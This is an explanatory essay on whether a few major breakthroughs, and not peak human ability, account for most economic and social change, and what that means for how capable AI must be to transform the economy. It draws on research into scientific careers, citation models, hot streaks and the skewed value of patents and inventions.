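# Do Rare Major Breakthroughs, Rather Than Peak Ability, Drive Large Social Change?

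## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true?

A breakthrough is a discovery or invention that makes possible a new line of work or a new use, such as the germ theory of disease or the transistor. Most scientific and technical work is incremental improvement, meaning a small gain in the cost, quality or use of something that already exists. Economists and historians disagree about how much of the rise in living standards comes from each, and psychologists disagree about how much breakthroughs depend on people of exceptional ability. Both disputes matter for predicting the effects of artificial intelligence. If large economic change depends on minds that appear only a few times in a generation, AI must match or surpass those minds before it changes the economy very much. Otherwise, AI with more ordinary ability might be enough.

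One argument is that AI need not surpass the most capable humans to transform the economy. Its premises are that even very productive people make only a few major discoveries or inventions in a lifetime, and that those few results account for most large economic and social change. A great scientist spends nearly all of a career not making great discoveries, so on this view breakthroughs look like an occasional by-product of a large amount of good expert work, and computers could supply such work in bulk.

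Gregor Mendel, who owes his lasting fame to one paper, illustrates the observation about careers. He is at the low end of the range of creative achievement described in Scientific American's *The Science of Genius*, which runs from a single notable contribution to a lifetime of prolific work. The inference from careers to AI is much weaker, because a rare result may need only luck, or it may need an exceptional person who also has luck, and you can't tell which from the rarity alone. Even a great sprinter sets few world records, but ten thousand good club runners will not set one between them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, came close to accepting both premises for biology. He reached nearly the opposite conclusion, however, because the same few people often make the major discoveries, "suggesting skill and not random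 search".

The conclusion that AI need not outdo the best humans could be true even if the whole argument about rare discoveries is wrong. The research group Epoch AI, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, expects AI's main economic effect to come from broad automation, the use of AI to do ordinary work throughout the economy.

### What "most" and "transform" mean

A few results can account for most change only if the value of results follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large outcomes make up much of the total. Suppose that, of a hundred inventions, ninety-nine are worth $1 million each and one is worth $200 million. The typical invention is worth $1 million, the average is about $3 million, and the most valuable one supplies two-thirds of the total. Human height is not heavy-tailed, so the tallest person in a group of a hundred adds only a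 little more than 1 percent to the group's combined height.

Economists usually track technical progress through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined labour and capital used to produce it. If a haulage firm delivers 10 percent more goods with the same drivers and lorries, its TFP rises by 10 percent, but if it needs 10 percent more of both to do so, its TFP stays the same. The gain could come from a radically new engine or from a hundred small savings, so a rise in TFP does not prove that a breakthrough caused it.

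General-purpose technologies make it even harder to assign credit. Steam and electricity are the standard examples. Firms use them across much of the economy, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. Much of the benefit comes from later improvements and applications, and it is partly a matter of convention whether to credit that benefit to the original breakthrough or to the people who improved it. The premise that a few results account for most change looks stronger if the original breakthrough gets the credit.

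### Two contrasts that are easily confused

Einstein's career lets us compare one mind at its best with the same mind on an ordinary day. The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* recounts that in 1905, within a short period, he wrote the papers that set out special relativity and the equivalence of mass and energy, and explained Brownian motion (the jitter of small particles in a fluid) and the photoelectric effect. He produced nothing comparable in most other years.

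Another comparison is between the best humans and competent experts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that Einstein and the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan outshone graduate students who could calculate about as well. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) build the same comparison into an economic model in *Genius on Demand*. Their routine workers can only apply existing knowledge, with some uncertainty, while their genius workers create new knowledge, at a cost that rises with its distance from what people already know. Adding routine workers to this economy therefore creates no new knowledge. The three economists assume this division to study its consequences, so the model is not evidence that real experts divide so cleanly, but it does describe a world in which the argument about AI would fail.

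Major results are rare in any one career, which shows a gap between a person's best days and the rest. The conclusion about AI concerns peak ability, meaning the level of the most capable humans in a field rather than that of a competent expert. Einstein still had exceptional ability on his unproductive days, including the judgment to know which problems were worth another look. The career evidence would support the conclusion only if competent experts also produce breakthroughs at some useful rate, or if enough of them together can do what an exceptional person does alone.

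### Two thresholds for AI

"Surpassing the most capable humans" and "transforming the economy" each have a published definition, and the definitions measure different things.

Amodei's essay defines a threshold of ability that he calls "powerful AI". Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, with more skill than the most capable humans, and can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment and robots. Millions of copies can run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where, as Fortune (2026) reported, he thought such systems might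 arrive within one to two years. Amodei uses the definition as the starting point for forecasts about the following five to ten years, which doesn't imply that less capable AI would leave the economy unchanged.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI by its effect on productivity growth. As the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger reports the definition, transformative AI raises TFP growth to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. If that average were 1 percent a year, output from a given amount of labour and capital would double in about 70 years. At 3 percent it would double in about 23 years, and at 5 percent in about 14. The definition doesn't specify the cause, which may be radically new goods and processes, a sudden abundance of cognitive labour, or new ways of organising firms. Wladawsky-Berger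 adds that AI could have an enormous effect on society without quite reaching human-level cognitive ability.

An early draft of the agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, mentions other definitions of transformative AI. One requires output growth of at least 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the average of the industrial age. An older one, from the philanthropic researcher Holden Karnofsky, requires a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Others are based on the share of human tasks AI can do. A productivity measure avoids a problem that the draft points out in these task-based definitions: machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks that people performed in 1800, and people moved on to other tasks.

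The measure is also demanding. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* cites a 2023 estimate by Briggs and Kodnani that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity, which is output per unit of labour. In the example above, the economy would need an extra 2 to 4 points of TFP growth to meet the economists' threshold. AI could therefore be the most important technology in decades and still not meet it.

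An AI could meet either threshold without meeting the other. One smarter than any laureate might spend most of its time waiting for laboratory results. One no better than a competent bookkeeper, planner and programmer might raise output in every office in the world. Economists have sometimes treated the two thresholds as one. In their introduction to a conference volume on transformative AI, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recall that they asked contributors to assume the technology already existed, and offered Amodei's "country of geniuses" as one description of it. Research that assumes genius-level AI can explore its effects, but is poorly suited to showing that those effects require genius. One contributor, the economist Ben Jones, nonetheless found that covering a broad range of tasks matters more than narrow superintelligence.

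Both thresholds may also be incomplete. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) treat economic change as something that happens when organisations compete, which makes the ability of a single AI agent the wrong thing to measure. Summarising the work, Imas separates competence (gains in individual skills such as coding) from coordination (the ability of agents to work together), and observes that the wider economy seems "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential gains in what agents can do. If coordination is what is missing, whether one AI can beat one Nobel laureate is less informative than it sounds.

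### An illustrative calculation

Competent AI might produce many breakthroughs if enough copies work at once. To use invented numbers, suppose that researchers achieve one major result for every 10,000 years of individual work. A million researchers would then produce 100 major results a year. Ten million AI copies with the same success rate would produce 1,000, even though no copy is better than the average researcher.

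This calculation depends mainly on the phrase "the same success rate". An average of one result per 10,000 researcher-years can arise in very different ways. Every researcher might have the same small chance, or one in a thousand might be exceptional and produce a major result every ten years while the rest never produce any. In the second case, a million researchers would include a thousand exceptional ones, who would together produce the same 100 results a year.

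| Major results per year (illustrative) | Everyone has the same chance | Only 1 in 1,000 has any chance |
|---|---|---|
| One million human researchers | 100 | 100 |
| Ten million AI copies of a typical researcher | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ten million AI copies of the most successful kind | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the right-hand column, both premises of the argument can be true while the conclusion is false, at least for discovery. The exceptional researchers there produce only about four major results in a forty-year career, and those results may well account for most economic change. Reality is presumably somewhere between the columns, but we can't tell where from the total number of breakthroughs.

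Almost nobody would succeed twice in the left-hand column's scenario, so repeated success by the same people would be evidence against it, though ambiguous evidence. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post from August 2025, suggests that we may credit great scientists' impact too readily to brilliance alone. Edison's early successes paid for his later inventions, and Einstein worked at a time when there were new data that few people had yet explained. A million artificial geniuses could not all have such opportunities. The human success rate reflects opportunity as well as ability, so even AI copies of equal ability might not match it.

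The calculation also treats the attempts as independent. Ten million copies of one model have the same training, so they may all try the same idea and overlook the same alternative. Some attempts also cannot start until others have finished. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) distinguishes routine research work, which many agents can share, from the chain of new insights that connects one routine phase to the next. Adding agents does not shorten that chain, because each insight depends on the one before. Amodei grants that some discoveries depend on earlier ones but thinks that many in biology, perhaps most, could be made in parallel. These positions are partly compatible, because a field may contain hundreds of separate chains, each of which still has to advance one insight at a time. Ten million copies could then work on many problems at once without finishing any particular one ten times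 sooner.

Experiments are also a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of the whole process and that nothing else can easily replace. If each copy ran at 10 to 100 times human speed, as in Amodei's definition, ten million of them would do 100 million to a billion researcher-years of thinking each year, and the same arithmetic would give 10,000 to 100,000 major results. But cells and animals grow at their own pace, as Amodei stresses, and particle physicists already have more theories than their data can distinguish between. According to *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a million Einsteins on one project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results.

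Even without such a bottleneck, ten times the effort might not bring ten times the results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an optimistic work, uses a simple model in which research effort rises about a thousandfold and yields somewhat more than a century of technological progress in a decade. That is an enormous acceleration, but far less than a thousandfold. If results grew with the cube root of effort, for example, going from one million researchers to ten million would raise the yearly count from 100 to about 215, not 1,000.

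Even many major results might not speed up economic growth. The Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, warns in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that millions of new geniuses might not bring a productivity boom if researchers' efficiency was never the main obstacle. The main obstacle might instead be, for example, that ideas now spread more slowly from the most productive firms to others.

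## How often does one person produce major work?

Real careers fall between the two extremes in the illustrative calculation, in which either every researcher has the same chance of a major result or only a rare few have any chance. Some people's work is consistently more successful than others', but which of a person's works turns out to be the important one is nearly random. By most standards, the typical career includes no major work, and people who do produce one rarely continue producing them for long.

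The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has argued since the 1970s that the quality of a creative person's output depends on its quantity and a good deal of luck. *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his papers, describes his 1977 study of ten classical composers. He divided each composer's life into five-year periods, counted the major and minor works in each, and found that composers produced more major works in the periods when they produced more works overall. In 1997 he built a model of whole careers on this idea, which by then he called the equal-odds rule.

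*Cumulative advantage and citation performance of repeat authors in scholarly journals* quotes his description of the relationship between hits and total works as "positive, linear, stochastic, and stable". A composer who writes twice as many pieces can expect about twice as many masterpieces, and the proportion of masterpieces stays the same. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write the rule as

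H = ρT + u

where H is a person's number of hits, T is the total number of works, ρ is the average hit rate and u is the person's deviation from what that rate predicts. If ρ is 2 percent, someone with 50 works can expect one hit and someone with 200 can expect four.

The rule's name is a little misleading, because people's hit rates can differ as long as they don't rise or fall with output. Some scientists publish a lot of work that few people cite, while others publish rarely but nearly always to great effect. Forthmann and Dumas reanalysed the records of 50 eminent American neurosurgeons and found that the rule fitted reasonably well, but six had earned far more citations relative to their output than almost all the others.

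The same pattern appears within single careers. *And, not or*, a study of members of the US National Academy of Sciences, compares years in which each scientist published more papers with years in which they published fewer. In the more productive years, the most-cited paper usually had more citations and the least-cited paper had fewer, while the average was no different. One would expect this if the number of papers a scientist published in a year did not affect how many citations each paper was likely to receive.

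Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, offers a reason why so few ideas succeed. He scores an idea from 0 to 1 on originality, usefulness and surprise, and multiplies the scores. An idea with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 gets only 0.32, and a perpetual-motion machine gets zero, however original, because it can't work. Most ideas therefore score near zero and very few score highly, so a scientist who wants more of the best ideas has to accept more bad ones. This argument is theoretical, but it fits the academy members' record.

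### When the best work comes

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) examined 2,887 physicists who had each published for at least 20 years. It measured each paper's impact by its citations ten years after publication. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between, which the paper calls the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prizewinning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

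Scientists tend to publish their most cited paper in the first 20 years of a career. Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, but not the publication dates, and found the same age pattern. So the physicists' most cited papers clustered at certain ages because they published more papers at those ages, not because each paper was better. Simonton said in UC Davis' *Research On Scientific Success Expands On Dean Simonton's Findings* that he had studied "the upper end of achievement" and that the new work reached similar results for a whole profession.

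But everyone who publishes has a most cited paper, and for most people it isn't major. Only 5 percent of the physicists ever wrote a paper that gained 200 citations in ten years.

*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that each of a person's top three works came at a random point in their career, as the random-impact rule predicts, but that the three came close together. The study covered 3,480 artists, measured by auction prices; 6,233 film directors, measured by IMDb ratings; and 20,040 scientists, measured by citations after ten years. A scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to come back to back as expected by chance, and the figures for artists and directors were only slightly lower.

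Liu and colleagues explain this with hot streaks, periods when a person's works have markedly more impact than usual. In their model, each person has one streak, which starts at a random point. The person's best work probably falls within the streak, so it also seems to come at random. When they fitted the model to the data, allowing up to three streaks per person, they found at least one in 91 percent of artists, 82 percent of directors and 90 percent of scientists. Of the scientists who had a streak, 68 percent had only one. Streaks typically lasted about 5.7 years for artists, 5.2 for directors and 3.7 for scientists, and people did not produce more works during them.

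Liu and colleagues define a streak relative to each person's own usual level, so the 90 percent figure can include little-cited scientists who never wrote anything that other scientists would call major.

In a follow-up, *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied what comes before a streak. They used neural networks to group artworks and films by style, and grouped scientists' papers by shared references. People tended to try a wider range of styles or topics than usual before a streak and to concentrate on a few once it began. Fenn worked on many topics before he settled on electrospray ionization, the method that won him the Nobel Prize, and Jackson Pollock experimented widely before his "drip period" of 1946 to 1950.

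A streak was less likely than usual when people explored without then concentrating, or concentrated without exploring first. When they explored and then concentrated, the chance of a streak was modestly higher than the baseline, by 20.5 percent for artists, 13.8 percent for directors and 19.2 percent for scientists. It is unclear which causes which, since a scientist who has just found something good has an obvious reason to stop exploring.

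Whether most scientists have streaks depends on how a streak is defined. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (Higashide, Miura and colleagues, 2024) points out that the earlier model smooths each career with a moving average, which can make a single successful paper look like a streak. The 3.7-year duration may partly result from that smoothing. The paper instead counts a streak when at least three of five consecutive papers are among a scientist's own top 10 percent. Only 35,495 of 100,000 scientists had one, and some of those streaks must have occurred by chance.

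These stricter streaks were more common at the beginning and end of careers than in the middle. Early streaks often involved repeated work with the same few co-authors, and late ones often involved large teams. A streak may therefore depend on a good laboratory or a well-funded project as much as on changes in the scientist's thinking.

### Exceptions to random timing

Jobs and incentives can also shift the timing of a person's best work. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 academics at US universities from five years before they gained tenure, a permanent post, to five years after. An academic's most cited paper tended to come before tenure, contrary to the random-impact rule. Comparison groups of researchers not specifically on a tenure line did follow the rule. After tenure, the academics took up more unusual work but wrote fewer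 highly cited papers, which suggests that the pressure to win tenure affects both what people attempt and how well others receive it.

Timing also looks different when researchers measure something other than citation counts. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Peak Innovation in Scientific Careers* (Li, Livan and Righi, 2023) used a disruption score, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the earlier work it drew on. A high score suggests that the paper changed its field's direction. Among 27,641 computer scientists and 34,527 physicists, the most disruptive paper came earlier in the career than chance would predict, and the scientist's other papers from that year were also more disruptive than usual.

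Their results also count against a simple reading of the equal-odds rule. Researchers who spent a long time on few papers had higher peak disruption, whereas those who published more had more citations. A person trying to change a field may therefore do better with fewer, longer attempts, but the statistical models explained only about 7 to 14 percent of the variation in peak disruption.

### How much of success belongs to the person

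If luck alone decided how well each paper did, prolific scientists would have better best papers simply because they had more chances. Sinatra and colleagues tested this and found that it didn't fit. Physicists whose best paper did very well also tended to do well with their other papers. They therefore proposed what they call the Q-model:

impact = Q × p

Here p is the potential of a particular project, which every scientist draws at random from the same heavy-tailed distribution. Q is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a scientist's career and raises or lowers the impact of everything they publish.

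A physicist's expected citations for a paper are the paper's draw of p multiplied by the physicist's Q. A typical draw is about 2.5, and the best of 100 draws is about 25. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 can therefore expect about 3 citations for a typical paper and 30 for the best of 100, while one with a Q of 10 can expect about 25 and 250.

| Expected citations after ten years | Q = 1.2 | Q = 10 |
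|---|---|---|
| A typical paper | 3 | 25 |
| The best of 100 papers | 30 | 250 |
| The best of 200 papers | 37 | more than 300 |

Even for the physicist with a Q of 10, most papers get a tenth of the citations of the best one. If the physicist with a Q of 1.2 writes another hundred papers, the citation count of their best paper rises by only seven, so writing more papers does little to make up for a low Q.

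Based on the distributions that Sinatra and colleagues fitted, most physics papers with at least 250 citations would come from very lucky people with a Q below 10, often around 5, rather than from those with the highest Q. A physicist with a Q of 10 would write such a paper about once in 120 attempts, compared with about once in 14,000 for a typical physicist, whose Q is about 2.5. But only about one physicist in 700 has a Q of 10 or more, while about one in 14 has a Q of 5 or more. This calculation assumes that the fitted curves hold far out in their tails, and a higher threshold than 250 citations would favour people with a higher Q.

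In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) applied the model to 28 fields in film, music, books and science, and compared how much p and Q each contributed to the variance of impact on a logarithmic scale. p's share was a little over half in every field, from 0.507 in classical and hip-hop music to 0.555 in space science and astronomy. In the 2016 physics data, p's share works out at about 0.8, perhaps because physicists who stay in the profession for 20 years vary less than entrants as a whole.

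The "luck" term, p, covers everything that varies from one work to the next, including the choice of problem and the people who helped. Michael Curtiz directed *Casablanca*, one of the best-known films ever made, but his Q is only 4.8 because none of his other films had comparable impact. Christopher Nolan has the highest Q of any director, at 1,719.

### What Q measures

Sinatra and colleagues found Q fairly stable, but it does not necessarily measure talent. For 95 percent of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the values from the first and second halves of the career differed by no more than chance would explain. Ranking scientists by Q also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, and much better than ranking them by number of papers. But Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that Q may reflect education, institution or the size of the field, and that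 the mathematics would be the same if it did, so testing whether ability itself causes discovery requires other kinds of evidence.

The physicist M. V. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, argues that talent may not be needed to explain the citation patterns. Scientists often copy references from other papers, sometimes without reading the works they cite. In his simulation, 1,000 equally able scientists each publish 25 papers, and later authors copy references, favoring scientists who already have many citations. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If an author's reputation had no effect on citations, that would happen only about 0.2 percent of the time.

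Simkin also found an error in Sinatra and colleagues' curve for pure chance. Correcting it makes the Q-model's advantage much smaller, though the model still fits better. His simulation shows that a self-reinforcing reputation can look like a stable personal talent, but it doesn't show that reputation accounts for all of Q. He accepts that citations are somewhat related to merit, because Abel Prize winners appear among the most cited mathematicians far more often than expected by chance.

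If the reputation from one success temporarily helps the next, only works released close together should have similar impact. A lasting personal advantage should make even works released far apart similar in impact. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, used this difference to study people who publish software packages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They measured impact by how many other packages came to depend on a person's work. Their main analysis covered about 14,000 careers, and they repeated it on a second group of people they had set aside.

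The biggest success came almost at random, with a slight lean towards the early part of the career. On average it fell 54.8 percent of the way through a person's works, where pure chance would have put it at 56.2 percent. To separate the two kinds of persistence, Ibrahim and Zaki fitted the correlation between works k positions apart with

r(k) = A + Bρᵏ

where A is the part that never fades and Bρᵏ is momentum that dies away as k grows. (This ρ is the rate at which momentum fades, not a hit rate.) The permanent part was about 19 percent of the total, so momentum accounted for most of the tendency of one success to predict the next.

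That division is uncertain because the records of which packages depended on which have a gap from January 2020 to August 2022. Filling the gap by interpolation makes impact look smoother, and that smoothness can show up as momentum in the fit. The permanent share was 18, 35 or 100 percent, depending on how the gap was handled and which half of the sample was used. A lasting difference between people appeared under every method, but, like Q, it may include visibility and position as well as skill.

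Ibrahim and Zaki also asked whether the pattern changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. AI tools could help weaker programmers catch up, or help those already ahead pull further away. For 421 people with enough work both before 2020 and after the start of 2023, the share of variation in impact due to the permanent factor rose from 0.29 to 0.38. It rose almost as much in an earlier group who had only grown older. The difference between the two rises was about 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.22 to +0.23, so a very large shift is unlikely, but the study could have missed a moderate one. The data end in September 2025 and do not show who used AI. The study measured how success is divided among programmers, so AI could have greatly raised everyone's output without changing the result.

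### Constant brilliance and social change

A person's best work is usually far better than their typical work, and a period of unusually good work, if they have one, typically lasts about a fifth of their career. This supports the premise that major results are rare even for very productive people. It gives less support to the idea that major results are a by-product of ordinary competence, because people with a high Q are much more likely to produce them. If the model applied to AI at all, an AI system with a typical physicist's Q would need to write over a hundred times as many papers as a physicist with a Q of 10 to produce the same number with more than 250 citations.

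More importantly, none of these studies measures social change. Citations show which papers other researchers mention, auction prices show what collectors will pay, and film ratings show what viewers enjoy. Simkin notes that Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is missing from a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists. He also describes a nonexistent paper that collected 400 citations. It was a sample reference in a publisher's template, and authors forgot to delete it or copied it from one another. Package counts come closer to measuring practical use, but a package that thousands of others depend on may save each user only a few minutes. A drug or an industrial process can change millions of lives even if its founding paper has an unremarkable citation count, so judging how much a few results matter to the economy requires estimates of what inventions are worth.

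## How much of the value of invention lies in a few inventions?

A small minority of inventions earns most of the money. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight data sets on inventions and young technology companies. The top 10 percent in each set earned 48 to 93 percent of the total returns.

"Returns" means something different from one dataset to another. A companion paper by Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, gives the details:

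| Dataset | What counts as the return | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 772 German inventions with German patents | Value according to the patent holder | 88% |
| 222 US inventions with German patents | Value according to the patent holder | 81–85% |
| 118 bundles of patents licensed by Harvard | Royalties, 1977–1995 | 84% |
| 350–466 bundles licensed by six US universities | Royalties in a single year, 1991 to 1994 | 91.5–93% |
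| 383 start-up investments (Venture Economics) | Gain or loss in the value of the investment | 62% |
| 670 start-up investments (Horsley Keogh) | Gain or loss in the value of the investment | 59% |
| 110 technology companies that went public in 1983–86 | Value in 1995 of $1,000 put into each | 62% |
| New drugs: 98 from the 1970s, 66 from 1980–84 | Estimated profits, discounted to the launch date | 55% and 48% |

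Three of the eight sets concern companies, which may own many inventions or succeed because of good management. The German and US patents are a select group, because their owners had paid 16,075 marks in renewal fees to keep each one in force for its full term. Owners had presumably let less valuable patents lapse, so the top tenth of all patents would have an even larger share of the total value. Drugs are the least unequal set, perhaps because several patents often protect one drug. The drug estimates also assume the same profit margin for every product, which would understate the profits of best-sellers if their margins were higher.

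Among the companies that went public, a few produced a large share of the value. An investor who set aside $1,000 for each of the 110 would have had $534,580 by the end of 1995. Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen accounted for about $208,000 of that, or 39 percent. Scherer and colleagues' original search had missed Microsoft, in which $1,000 would have become $129,958. Including it would have raised the total by almost a quarter.

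### The tail index

A Pareto distribution is a standard way to describe this kind of inequality. In it, the number N of inventions worth at least V is

N = kV^(−α)

where k sets the scale and α is the tail index. A lower α means that very valuable inventions are less rare. If α is 3, only an eighth as many inventions are worth at least $2 million as are worth at least $1 million. If α is 1, half as many are.

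When α is above 1, the most valuable fraction q of inventions has this share of the total value:

share = q^(1−1/α)

An invention in that top fraction is worth at least q^(−1/α) times the minimum. In a Pareto distribution, the average value above any cut-off is a fixed multiple of the cut-off, so the top group's average is also q^(−1/α) times the overall average. Multiplying this ratio by q, the fraction of inventions in the group, gives the formula.

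| Share of total value | α = 1.5 | α = 1.2 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 46% | 68% | 81% |
| Top 1% | 22% | 46% | 66% |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | 32% | 53% |
| Top one in a million | 1% | 10% | 28% |

A small difference in α can greatly change the share of total value that comes from the very top inventions. With an α of 1.5, the top one in a million inventions account for very little of the total value, but with an α of 1.1 they account for more than a quarter.

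Real data follow the formula only roughly. Scherer and colleagues estimated an α of 1.22 for the most valuable quarter of drugs from the 1970s and 1.36 for those from the early 1980s. With these estimates, the formula gives the top tenth of drugs 66 percent of the value in the 1970s and 54 percent in the early 1980s, but their actual shares were 55 and 48 percent. In all the other datasets, the estimated α for the most valuable cases was below 1, where the formula doesn't work.

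Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, also found very low values of α for financial returns, around 0.6 to 1, compared with 3 to 5 for the number of times later patents cited a patent. They estimated α from the upper end of each distribution. Their data on returns came from surveys of patent values in the Netherlands and the UK and a small set of Harvard licence revenues.

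A Pareto distribution with an index (α) of 1 or below has no finite average. Any actual sample does have one, but it tends to keep rising as the sample grows, because a larger sample is likely to include an invention valuable enough to pull it up. With an α of 0.7, roughly the figure for returns in a 2004 version of the study, a sample ten times as large would typically have an average about 2.7 times as high. The average value of past inventions would then be a poor guide to the value of future ones, and a government or investor couldn't remove the risk by backing more projects. Scherer and Harhoff draw much the same lesson from their data. They recommend supporting many projects and judging a technology programme by its few big successes, not by how many projects fail.

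It is uncertain whether the distribution of invention values has a finite average. Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, found that a log-normal distribution fitted the patents in the German survey better than a Pareto distribution. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, can be extremely unequal, but its average is always finite. Silverberg and Verspagen agree that the distributions look log-normal overall, but argue that their extreme ends are heavier than a log-normal distribution allows. There are few cases at those ends (Scherer and colleagues' estimate for Harvard's most valuable patents rests on only 30), so the question is hard to settle with the data, but the values are very unequal either way.

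The formula gives the top tenth of patents only about 22 percent of all citations if α is 3, and about 16 percent if α is 5. If citations to scientific papers are also spread more evenly than economic value, citation studies of careers understate how unequal a person's works are in economic value.

### Can chance produce such inequality?

Very unequal outcomes can develop among things that began as equals, so the few inventions that are worth so much were not necessarily far better from the start. Suppose 1,024 companies each start with a value of $1 million, and each year every company's value either doubles or halves, with equal probability. After ten years, on average, 56 of them, or about 5 percent, would have two-thirds of the total value. Economists call this a Gibrat process. Because each change multiplies a company's current value, the distribution of values approaches a log-normal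 distribution after many steps.

The companies that went public behaved somewhat like this. Scherer and colleagues found that their share prices moved roughly at random from month to month and that their ranking often changed. Their values also became more unequal. Among the 13 most valuable companies, α fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995. There were exceptions, such as Microsoft, whose early success helped secure its later success because IBM had chosen its operating system for personal computers.

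Failure alone would not produce so much inequality. An older survey of 16 companies by the economist Edwin Mansfield found that 57 percent of research projects met their technical goals, 65 percent of those reached the market, and 74 percent of those earned an adequate return, so 27 percent succeeded at all three stages. Scherer and colleagues simulated firms that differed only in their odds at these stages, and the top tenth earned just 23.8 percent of the profits. Their most detailed simulations suggest that the opportunities themselves are very unequal, so a company's success depends partly on which opportunity it pursues.

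As with citations, then, very unequal returns are not by themselves evidence of equally unequal talent.

### Finding breakthroughs in nine million patents

Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, looked for important patents without using either money or citations. They compared the texts of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. On their measure, a breakthrough is a patent that is unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones. A January 2020 version explains the method:

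1. Count the words in each patent, leaving out very common and very rare ones.
2. Give more weight to terms that few earlier patents had used. "Alternating current" counts heavily in Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor because the term was then new. A standard method would look at all patents, including later ones, and give the term little weight because it eventually became so common.
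3. Score the similarity of each pair of patents from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the same words in the same proportions. Both texts get the word weights from the date of the earlier patent.
4. Add up each patent's similarity to patents filed in the previous five years (BS) and in the next ten years (FS). Its importance is FS / BS.
5. Subtract the average score for patents issued in the same year, because language and the quality of the scanned texts change over time. The top 10 percent of all patents are the breakthroughs.

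A patent with a BS of 20 and an FS of 60 would score 3 before the adjustment in the last step, while one with 60 for both would score 1. Elias Howe's 1846 patent for a sewing machine scores high because no patent from the previous five years closely resembled it, while sixteen from the next five did. A 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system also resembles later patents, but it resembles many earlier ones as well.

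Kelly and colleagues divided the number of breakthroughs each year by the US population and found three waves. The first, from 1870 to 1880, included the telephone and electric lighting. The second, from 1920 to 1935, came largely from chemicals and plastics. The third began in 1985 and came largely from computing, genetics and telecommunications.

Productivity tended to grow faster after years with more breakthroughs. In the 2018 working paper, which counted only the top 5 percent of patents as breakthroughs, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 2.5 percent higher total factor productivity (TFP) five years later. A similar index based on citations had no statistically significant link to productivity. The online appendix to the 2021 paper, which uses the top 10 percent, reports that for the period after the Second World War, TFP growth was about half a percentage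 point a year faster following more breakthroughs, and that for 1889 to 1957, growth in output per hour was about 1.5 to 2 points faster.

Past productivity growth did not predict the number of breakthroughs, so it is less likely that booms led to more breakthroughs. But something else, such as better education, could have increased both productivity growth and the number of breakthroughs. The results also don't show how much of the growth came from the breakthroughs themselves and how much from later improvements to them.

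The method misses some famous inventions. Kelly and colleagues tested it on about 250 historically significant patents, which on average scored higher than 78 percent of all patents after the adjustment for year. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone and the Wright brothers' airplane are at the very top. But according to the appendix, Louis Pasteur's patent for pasteurisation scored higher than only 26 percent of patents, Alfred Nobel's dynamite higher than 9 percent, and Morse code higher than 3 percent. Milton Bradley's 1866 patent for a board game is near the 100th percentile. The ten-year limit may lower the scores of inventions that took longer to catch on, and errors in the scanned text can make related patents look different. A sudden surge of patenting in one field can make ordinary patents look influential.

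### How few is "a few"?

The top tenth of nine million patents is about 900,000, or more than 5,000 a year. An inventor with 50 patents of average quality could expect five of them to be in the top tenth. The patents in the top tenth are clearly not all major inventions, which even a very productive person makes only a few times in a lifetime. So the finding that the top tenth has most of the value doesn't show that major inventions do.

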